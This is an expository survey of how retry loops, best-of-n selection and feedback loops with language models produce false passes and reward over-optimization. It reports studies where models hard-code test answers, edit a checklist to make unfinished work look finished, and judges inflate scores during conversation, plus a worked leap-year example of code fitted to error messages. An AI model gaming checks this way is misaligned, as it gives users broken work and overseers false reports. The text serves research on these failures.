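If two models have the same $T$ and $F$ on a task, false passes will make up a larger share of the less accurate model's accepted solutions, even though its mistakes are no harder to catch. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well, which may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption.

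The false passes themselves look like ordinary bugs. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list, and a model called CodeGen wrote this:

```
return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The code picks out the right numbers but also turns each one into an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contained only integers, so the code passed. Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen false passes and found logical errors, unhandled edge cases and code that was too slow. They reported no deliberate attempts to exploit the tests. The false passes also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct solutions did.

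Much of the effect comes from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing solutions were correct. The models are now old and the tasks are short, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The study used tests written by people. A loop that relies on tests written by a model could do worse, because those tests may be wrong.

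### When to stop trying

For a single question with a known accuracy, attempt 50 is as likely to be correct as attempt 1. Over a mixed set of questions, later attempts are less likely to be correct, because the loop finishes the easy questions early and leaves mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a single-attempt accuracy of 87%, and 42% are hard, with an accuracy of 13%. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones.

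With those numbers, the first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct solution that passes and an 11% chance of producing a false pass. If the tests reject it, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and a second rejection lowers it to about 3%. A third attempt then has a 15% chance of a correct solution and a 21% chance of a false pass. The odds are worse because the rejections are evidence that the task is one the model usually gets wrong, not because the model has changed.

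The best time to stop therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does. In their main experiment on this question, Stroebl and colleagues gave the loop 1 point for a correct solution and nothing for giving up, and deducted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for a false pass. They deducted nothing for computing. They shuffled each task's 200 stored solutions 1,000 times and recorded the average reward for every limit on attempts. When the penalty for a false pass was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared.

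Stroebl and colleagues report in their summary that the best number of attempts is often below 10. This result depends on assuming that a false pass does harm and a visible failure does not. If a false pass does no harm, another attempt can never lower the reward, so the loop might as well continue. Even when false passes did harm, the best limit was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, especially when the harm was small. The researchers could not explain the difference between models, and they offer no evidence about how much harm false passes do in real software projects. The harm is presumably large for code that handles passwords and small for a script that somebody will run once and check by eye.

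The same reasoning gives a simple stopping rule. If a false pass costs $c$ times as much as a correct answer is worth, another attempt is worthwhile on average only when

$$aT>c\,(1-a)F$$

With the 5% check and $c=4$, an attempt helps on average only if the model's accuracy is above one in six. At an accuracy of 1%, every attempt makes things worse on average, so it is better not to run the loop at all.

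Without such a rule, a retry loop spends most of its attempts on the questions where an acceptance is the weakest evidence of a correct answer. In a survey of 221 papers on dividing computation between questions, Bae found at least 13 whose methods deliberately give the hardest questions the most attempts. Bae considers this close to optimal when the model can solve most of the questions within its budget, but wasteful when it can't. For the allocation methods Bae tested, even good advance information about which questions were solvable stopped helping once false acceptances were as common as correct answers.

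### Right answers from wrong reasoning

When a mathematics problem has a known numerical answer, a program can check a model's answer by comparing two numbers, but this check can accept a solution with faulty reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions behind the correct answers. A solution counted as a false positive if its final answer was right but its reasoning contained a logical, conceptual or calculation error, or skipped an essential step.

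The gap between the automatic and human scores persisted as the number of samples grew. False positives were more common on harder problems, which is consistent with the formula. Llama models had more of them than models specialized in mathematics, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama had more than a specialized 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ samples has the right final answer, so a loop that retried up to $N$ times until the answer matched would get the same score. Pass@N was far higher than the score for picking one sample with a reward model, but its share of false positives was also substantially higher. Much of its advantage disappeared once people checked the reasoning.

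Whether these count as false passes depends on what the user wanted. Bad reasoning doesn't matter to an engineer who needs only the number, but it does to a teacher who wants a worked solution or a developer who plans to train another model on the reasoning. The definition is also strict, because it includes solutions that skip a step but may contain nothing false. Wang and colleagues found that using another model to check the reasoning was not a reliable fix, since even GPT-4o was poor at spotting the errors. They did not test models trained to reason at length, so the rates may differ for current systems.

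### Random edits that pass the tests

Software engineers ran into this problem years before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a 2009 tool for automatic program repair, takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It makes random edits, such as deleting a statement or copying one from elsewhere in the program, until some version passes every test.

GenProg also builds on versions that pass more of the tests, so it does more than filter candidates. A later tool, RSRepair, dropped that step and only retried, drawing random edits until one passed.

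*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the repairs reported for GenProg, RSRepair and a third tool. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting some of the program's functionality. Many did not produce the outputs that the tests were meant to require, because the scripts that ran the tests had errors. Some introduced security holes. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found at least as many correct repairs as the earlier tools.

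Deletion did so well because, when a test fails on a crashing feature, removing the feature stops the crash, and the loop accepts the result unless another test depends on that feature. There are also many ways to delete something and very few ways for a random edit to fix a subtle bug, so in the formula $a$ was tiny and $F$ was not.

Program repair is a clear example of what selection can do by itself. GenProg's edits were random, so neither goals nor training can explain why it deleted failing features. These deletions became common among accepted repairs because the loop kept whatever passed.

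In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) ran GenProg and a random-search tool on buggy programs written by students, then checked the repairs with tests the tools had not used. The repairs were unlikely to increase the share of these tests that a program passed. For programs that already passed most tests, a repair was as likely to break something as to fix something. Repairs were better when the tests used to find them covered more of the program. The students' own fixes were just as prone to passing the available tests while failing others.

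## Picking the highest-scoring of many samples

A retry loop accepts any output that reaches a fixed pass mark, but best-of-n selection takes the highest-scoring of n samples, so the score needed to win tends to rise with n. With 10 samples, the winner comes from the top 7% of the model's outputs by score about half the time. With 1,000 samples, it comes from the top 0.07% about half the time.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this in terms of ranks. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's outputs that score below a given output, and let $g(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at that rank. The average quality of the winner is then

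$$V(n)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n\,u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current winner, so its value depends mostly on whether $g$ is still rising around rank $1-1/n$. More draws can make the result worse on average only if $g$ decreases somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring outputs are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

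A scoring flaw that affects only the highest-scoring outputs rarely changes the result when $n$ is small. If scores are misleading only among the top 0.1% of outputs, best-of-10 returns one of those outputs in 1% of runs and best-of-1,000 does so in 63%. Developers usually test reward models for average accuracy on ordinary outputs, which include few of the high-scoring outputs that best-of-$n$ selects when $n$ is large.

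### The over-optimization curve

Over-optimization means raising a proxy score past the point where further increases come with worse real results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it for language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of a human. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict those labels. They then picked the best of $n$ answers by proxy score and checked its gold score.

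The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, they fitted it with the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, $R$ is the gain in gold score over a single draw, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. They chose this form after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it on a new run with up to 60,000 draws, which makes the fit more convincing than most.

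The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Since KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, the decline takes far more draws than the rise. If the peak came at 147 draws (4 nats), best-of-1,000 would keep 95% of the peak gain, best-of-60,000 would keep 66%, and the gain would reach zero at about 24 million draws.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so selection could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, it gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that where the peak fell depended more on the proxy than on the model writing the answers, though two model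 sizes are thin evidence.

The experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold model was itself only a stand-in for people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. In their simplified theory, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain is at most

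$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons the proxy is based on, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the rest.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. According to the theory, $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, which for best-of-n means that the number of draws should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. However, adding comparisons raises the limit slowly. Ignoring $p$, it takes a trillion comparisons to double the limit reached with a thousand.

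### When wrong answers vary more

The downturn in the curve is simpler to explain for questions with a definite right answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the correct and wrong answers among the $n$ samples. The loop returns a correct answer exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

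Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. With two draws, selection helps if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one, which for bell curves just means $\mu_c>\mu_w$. With many draws, the spread takes over, because the highest of $m$ draws from a bell curve is roughly

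$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

Drawing more samples increases the effect of the scores' spread on the highest score, but not the effect of their mean. So if correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls, eventually toward zero.

Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference in size between the groups, gives

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

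and solving for $n$ gives the crossover

$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.3 between the spreads, $n^*$ is about 259. Halving the gap between the means lowers it to about 4, and halving the gap between the spreads instead raises it to about 4.5 billion. Small errors in estimating either gap can therefore change $n^*$ greatly.

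The crossover is where the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one, and the best number of draws can be much smaller. Take the first example, with spreads of 1 and 1.3, and suppose half of all single answers are correct. Integrating over the scores numerically gives these accuracies:

| Draws | Winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 50 | 70% |
| 259 | 64% |
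| 1,000 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 43% |

Accuracy peaks at around 15 draws and has fallen 7 points by the crossover. At 10,000 draws, the highest-scoring answer is less likely to be correct than a single answer picked at random. Yano and colleagues say that $n^*$ is not the exact optimum, although it was close to the best $n$ in their own synthetic tests.

They turn the formula into a stopping rule that needs no labelled answers. As the scores come in, a program fits two overlapping bell curves to them and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops sampling if the curve with the lower mean is wider and the estimated $n^*$ is no greater than the number of draws so far, then returns the highest-scoring answer. It never stops before 32 draws, because the approximation is unreliable for small samples.

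Tests of the rule used stored answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With the reward model that showed the most trouble, the rule raised accuracy and saved computation on problems where best-of-n accuracy eventually declined. It didn't raise accuracy on problems where drawing more answers kept helping.

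In the example above, a rule with perfect estimates would stop at about 259 draws, well past the peak but before most of the damage. The rule also depends on the higher curve representing the correct answers. If the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, the program swaps the curves' labels, and no one could detect the mistake from the scores alone.

### Which errors cause a decline

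Picking by a noisy score does not necessarily lower true quality, however many samples are drawn. Gui, Shao and colleagues analyze the case where the score is the true quality, which has an upper limit, plus a random error.

| Error in the score | Quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, the same for all outputs | Keeps improving toward the maximum |
| Laplace, with more frequent large errors | Improves, then levels off |
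| Heavy-tailed, with very large errors not that rare | Can improve, but returns to the average of a single draw |
| Bell curve, but widest for bad outputs | Can end below a single draw |

A very high score could come from an excellent output with a modest error or a mediocre one with a larger error. If errors follow a bell curve, the larger error is so much less likely that the excellent output is the better explanation. If errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. The last row shows the effect that Yano and colleagues describe, where errors vary more for wrong answers.

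Gui, Shao and colleagues found few serious failures of best-of-n selection in public data. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 stored answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions involved the same set of Python programming problems. For three of those six reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, picking the top-scoring program was worse than picking one at random, by as much as 17 percentage points.

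They then chose a limit on $n$ using half of the data and tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six bad combinations and by less than 1 point overall, compared with always drawing 32 answers. The reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs identified the risky combinations almost as well as the new measure of the top scores did. Failures were rare, which is reassuring for someone drawing 32 answers, but this doesn't show how common they would be with 10,000.

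Scoring errors can do more damage when a program scores partial answers and drops those with low scores. According to *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, such searches beat plain repeated sampling when there are few samples but eventually fall behind as the number grows, because scoring errors sometimes eliminate every line of reasoning that would have led to a correct answer. A best-of-n loop keeps all its finished answers until it chooses one, so any correct answer among them can still be chosen.

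### Choosing the number of draws

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They describe four ways true quality can change with more selection: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the third case, they call the turning point the hacking threshold and look for ways to stop there.

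They call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows quality to keep rising, so the name is too strong. They also claim that quality has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose the top 10% of outputs by score are good, except for those between the top 0.1% and the top one in a million, and all other outputs are bad. A single draw is good about 10% of the time, best-of-50 about 95%, best-of-50,000 about 5%, and best-of-10,000,000 almost always, so quality turns twice. Gui, Shao and colleagues avoid this problem because they prove only that best-of-n can have no more turning points than $g$ has.

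Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random. The program picks a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one to guarantee at least one draw, and runs best-of-n with the total. The average number of draws is $\mu+1$, and $\mu$ can be any positive number, so a developer can adjust the amount of selection smoothly instead of in whole draws. If the program first converts the scores to ranks, the distribution of outputs comes very close to the one that ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce. For the same average proxy score, the two KL divergences differ by no more than 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent over-optimization, and true quality rose and fell much as it did under best-of-n.

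HedgeTune, their method for finding the threshold, needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its rank $u$ and looks for the setting at which a little more selection would neither raise nor lower the average true score. For best-of-n this means solving

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

where $r(u)$ is the true score at rank $u$. The left-hand side is the derivative of average true quality with respect to $n$. The developer does this once and then uses the resulting $n$ without further true scores. The true scores might come from a better reward model that is too expensive to run on every answer.

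Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the true score fall as the proxy score rose, but only among the highest-scoring responses. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a softened version that picks one of the $n$ outputs at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely. When the change affected the top 5% of responses, the softened version gave a 10% higher average true score from about 50 draws onward. In a more realistic test with trained proxies, some proxies were so poor that the best choice was not to select at all.

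All of this requires some access to ground truth, and the calibration data must include the outputs that cause the problem, even if they are rare.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found best-of-n suboptimal and proposed a more pessimistic way of selecting. Block later worked with Sriraman on a response, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), which defends the ordinary method. The papers reach different conclusions because they measure success and the reward model's error differently. Huang, Block and colleagues measure success by average true reward, and error by the squared difference between the reward model's scores and the true ones. Sriraman and Block measure success by how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and error by how often the reward model misorders two ordinary answers.

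By those measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is close to the best any method can do in the worst case with the same samples and scores, because it makes any output at most $n$ times as likely. If the reward model misorders a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary pairs, the winner's success rate according to the reward model can differ from its real success rate by at most $n\varepsilon$. With one pair in 1,000 misordered, the difference is at most 1 percentage point for best-of-10. For best-of-1,000 the bound is 100 points, which is the largest difference possible anyway.

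So the defence still leaves room for over-optimization at large $n$, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Their remedy is to draw $N$ answers and return a random one from the top $N/M$, with $M$ fixed in advance. As $N$ grows, the cutoff settles at a fixed score instead of continuing to rise, and the method approaches a random draw from all outputs above that score. Retry-until-pass gives the same result when one output in $M$ passes.

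How persuasive their defence is depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally, as one loss each. That seems reasonable for comparing chatbot replies, where nobody has a meaningful scale for quality. It is a poor measure for a loop that writes database commands, because one rare output could matter more than all the others combined.

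### Selecting a robot's next move

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested selection on a simulated robot arm. A fixed model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulation predicted the result of each and scored it for progress and safety. The highest-scoring sequence went to the robot, which carried out five control steps before the process started again. The researchers deliberately made the second simulation inaccurate, sometimes by adding random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and sometimes by making the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 cases, with ten repetitions for each setting.

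The most striking results come from tasks the researchers picked for showing the effect. The first two rows below cover all 60 cases.

| Cases | Draws | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, flawed check | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| All 60, accurate check | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
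| Handing over a soda, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Across all cases, selecting with a flawed check was slightly better than not selecting. It kept about half of the improvement in safe completion that an accurate check gave, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations. The soda and banana rows come from ten episodes per setting, so chance could explain part of the change. The tasks were also chosen for their results, which makes them look worse than a typical task.

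The individual decisions are better evidence. In one analysis, Khattar and colleagues took stored decisions from runs with position errors and selected only among moves that the check predicted to be safe. The number of selected moves that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter filter based on the same predictions could not have removed these moves, because the check had already predicted they were safe.

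Softened selection helped in some conditions. With the weak-arm error and 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, which is higher than the accurate check achieved with ordinary best-of-n. The accurate check covers only the next five steps, so it too is a proxy for finishing the task safely, and always picking the candidate it scores highest isn't necessarily the best policy.

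### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide the failures covered by Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. Gao and colleagues use this taxonomy to interpret their curves. It also helps separate the effects that independent sampling can cause by itself from those that require something else.

Regressional effects come from ordinary noise. If the score is true quality plus an independent error, the winner probably had an error in its favor. Suppose quality and error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 draws will then score about 3.5 above the average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above it. Any best-of-n loop with a noisy score overestimates its winner in this way. With this kind of noise, the winner is still better on average than a single draw, and more draws improve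 it further.

Extremal effects appear when the selected outputs are unlike those the scorer was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores for length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main reason their gold scores fell. Independent sampling can produce this effect, since a large enough $n$ will turn up unusual outputs even if no single call is optimizing for them.

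Causal effects arise when the measured feature correlates with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be longer, for example, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues suggest that selecting for length could yield longer answers that are no better. However, a loop that only chooses among finished answers doesn't pad any of them. If the model's longer answers are more informative on average, choosing long ones will also choose informative ones, at least until the lengths become extreme. A causal effect in the strict sense requires something that changes the feature, such as training that rewards length or a prompt that asks for longer answers. A reward model that learned the link between length and quality from other writers can still lead to bad choices, but in that case length is a source of error in the score.

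Adversarial effects require a model that tries to manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned against extending their curves to models capable of it. Drawing independent samples from a myopic model doesn't make it try to manipulate the score, though the selected answer can still happen to exploit the scorer. If a model has learned in training to write for its scorer, best-of-n selection will return such answers more often than single calls do, but the model was already producing them before selection.

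## Feeding each failure into the next attempt

When a loop updates the prompt with each failed attempt and the reason it failed, the distribution of the model's outputs changes after every attempt. The loop then steers what the model writes as well as choosing which attempts to keep.

The earlier bounds on rare outputs no longer apply. Each attempt now has its own probability of belonging to some unwanted type, and the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts does is at most

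$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\cdots+\varepsilon_n$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is the probability for attempt $k$, averaged over everything the loop might have added to the prompt by then. Someone who tests single outputs measures only $\varepsilon_1$.

### Error messages that give away the answers

Suppose a model has no idea what a leap year is and changes its code just enough to fit the messages it has received. The three tests from the earlier example could then produce this run:

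| Attempt | Code | First failure reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return False` | is_leap(2024) returned False, expected True |
| 2 | `return True` | is_leap(2023) returned True, expected False |
| 3 | `return year != 2023` | is_leap(1900) returned True, expected False |
| 4 | `return year not in (2023, 1900)` | None |

The accepted function is wrong for 302 of the 400 years from 2001 to 2400. After three failures the prompt contains every expected output, so the model can pass without knowing anything about the calendar. A myopic model can produce this whole run, because each call only has to answer a prompt that already includes some of the expected outputs.

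The advantage of feedback over guessing grows quickly with the number of tests. With 20 yes-or-no tests, a loop that guessed a complete answer key independently each time would need about a million attempts on average, even if the model knew which years the tests used. If each failure message contains one expected output, 21 attempts are enough.

An honest programmer needs the same messages. A model that starts with "divisible by 4" learns from them that 1900 should return False. It could then add the rule about century years, which leaves one wrong year in 400, or a line that covers only 1900, which leaves three in 400. The check accepts both, so the choice depends on the model.

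### The same model with and without feedback

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) compared fresh attempts with attempts that followed feedback. In one task, a model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research work looked finished. In the feedback condition, the model saw its reward after each attempt, wrote a reflection on how to improve, and tried again with all of this still in its context.

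GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in this way in 10,000 fresh attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with feedback. The first result suggests a true rate below about 0.03% per fresh attempt, so even ten independent attempts would produce such an edit in fewer than 0.3% of runs. With feedback, the rate for the other models, which included GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, rose from just above zero to as much as 97%.

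This is good evidence that feedback can bring out behaviour that independent sampling would almost never find. It is weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the task had no honest way to earn a high reward. The feedback condition also added a score, a request to reflect and a record of earlier attempts together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. All the models went through the same kind of loop, so the difference between 2% and 97% comes mainly from the models. In the most extreme task, where gaming meant rewriting the reward function, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini succeeded with feedback alone.

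Feedback can improve a model's responses even when it includes no explanation. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models all their previous responses with a numerical reward for each. The responses improved as this record grew, even when the same model had assigned the rewards.

How well such a loop works depends heavily on its design. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly revise programs and prompts. For programs that play Atari video games, the model made each revision after either a single move or a longer stretch of play. Each schedule worked better in four of the eight games. For prompts that answer reasoning questions, showing the model more examples per revision often sped up early progress, but accuracy could then level off.

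The starting code mattered too. In one prediction contest, the best program that began as several functions beat 86.6% of the entries on the leaderboard, while the best that began as a single function beat 72.7%. In another contest, the single function did better. These results are the best of five runs, and the two designs had almost the same average accuracy in the first contest, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, predicting what a feedback loop will return requires knowing where it started and what its designer let the model see, neither of which is needed to predict the results of independent sampling.

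### A judge inside the conversation

In-context reward hacking is specification gaming that develops during a conversation, while the model's weights stay the same. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by a different group (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), summarizes that study's tweet experiment, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement from simulated readers. As engagement rose, so did toxicity, which the loop did not measure.

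Pan, He and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where a judge's score and human scores diverge even though both follow the same instructions. They started with 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human annotators with a background in the humanities later scored every version using the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

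With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays went up.

This loop passed on the latest version each time instead of selecting among versions, and its check in effect became more lenient as it went on. The researchers suggest that the author and judge made the same mistakes because they were the same model. But a third copy of GPT-3.5, which scored each essay without seeing the conversation, stayed close to the human scores. That copy presumably had the same blind spots, so the conversation the author and judge shared seems a better explanation.

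The other comparisons fit that explanation only partly. The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, a real gap could easily have gone undetected. A user who asks for several rounds of changes may act much like the judge.

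### When the feedback is wrong

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the tweet or essay experiments with current models. The closest later test uses code. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, took 184 competition programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that no correct program could pass them. After each attempt, the loop showed the model one failing test, which could be correct or wrong. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the model's programs worked.

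All six models tested got worse over the rounds, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For most, the largest drop came in the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept declining, although it improved from round to round when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to break its program to satisfy a wrong test and then repair it after a correct one.

In the leap-year example, the mistaken test counts 1900 as a leap year. An ordinary retry loop passes that test only when the model happens to write a rule like "divisible by 4". A feedback loop shows the model the message "is_leap(1900) returned False, expected True", and the model may then write that rule on its next try.

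For most models, the most common error was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drift, in which the model concludes that it misunderstood the problem and solves a different one. This made up 40% to 70% of the errors, according to labels from GPT-5, which agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples. It is debatable whether this counts as gaming, since a programmer who trusts the tests might also decide that the written problem was wrong, but the user ends up with a broken program either way.

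The same paper also has some of the most relevant evidence on myopic training. Its training method is myopic at the level of a single revision, because it rewards each program for its immediate result on the hidden tests and gives no credit for effects on later rounds. Yet training Qwen3 8B, a small model, with this method after some ordinary single-attempt training raised its labelled gaming errors from 229 to 855. About half of the 855 were hard-coded answers.

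The training had not rewarded hard-coding, because hard-coding the answer to one visible test doesn't help a program pass the hidden ones. A more likely cause is that the error messages during training were always correct, so the model learned to rely on them. When Chen and colleagues added wrong messages to the training data, the errors fell to 85. The share of correct programs rose by 2.8 percentage points with the wrong messages, but fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over the run without them.

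### How much a hidden test set gives away

Hiding the tests doesn't fully solve the problem if the loop still reports the results. Each result reveals a little about the tests, which the next attempt can use. Statisticians have studied the same problem with holdout sets, which are data kept back to check a conclusion drawn from other data.

Suppose a check runs each program on 2,000 cases drawn at random from real use and accepts it if it gets at least 95% of them right. Call the result a false pass if the program gets 90% or less right in real use. For a program written without any information about the cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a false pass to

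$$e^{-2\times 2000\times 0.05^2}=e^{-10}\approx 0.0045\%$$

If the loop reports only that an attempt failed, the model always writes attempt 40 after the same history of 39 plain rejections. The attempts are therefore effectively a list fixed in advance. Over 100 attempts, the chance of a false pass is at most 100 times the chance for a single attempt, or 0.45%.

Now suppose each rejection also includes one yes-or-no fact about the cases. After $k$ facts there are $2^k$ possible histories. Each may lead to a different program, and any of those programs might happen to do well on these particular 2,000 cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove that feedback of $k$ bits multiplies the chance of failure by at most $2^k$. For the next attempt, that gives

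$$P(\text{false pass})\le 2^k e^{-10}$$

After 15 facts the right-hand side is above 1, so the guarantee no longer holds. Restoring it takes about 139 more test cases for each extra fact. A message that identifies one failing case out of 2,000 carries about 11 bits, so two such messages are enough to void the guarantee. This is a worst-case limit, and a model that uses the messages to fix real bugs may never come near it. The calculation covers only overfitting to the sample, not errors in the expected outputs.

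Scores can leak information too. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see each score on a public leaderboard. An entrant could submit random yes-or-no guesses, keep those that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions would produce an entry that scores about 61% on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, though its real accuracy would still be 50%.

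Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Scores can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so there are far fewer possible histories for later submissions to exploit. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden labels, the error in the leaderboard grows at most like

$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

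compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ under the attack when the host publishes every score. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the second expression by ten. With 4,000 labels, it multiplies the first by only about 1.1.

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, gives an analyst free use of one data set and restricts access to a second, the holdout. When the analyst asks for an average, the program computes it on both sets. If the two values are close, it returns the one from the first set, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the two values differ for only a few of them.

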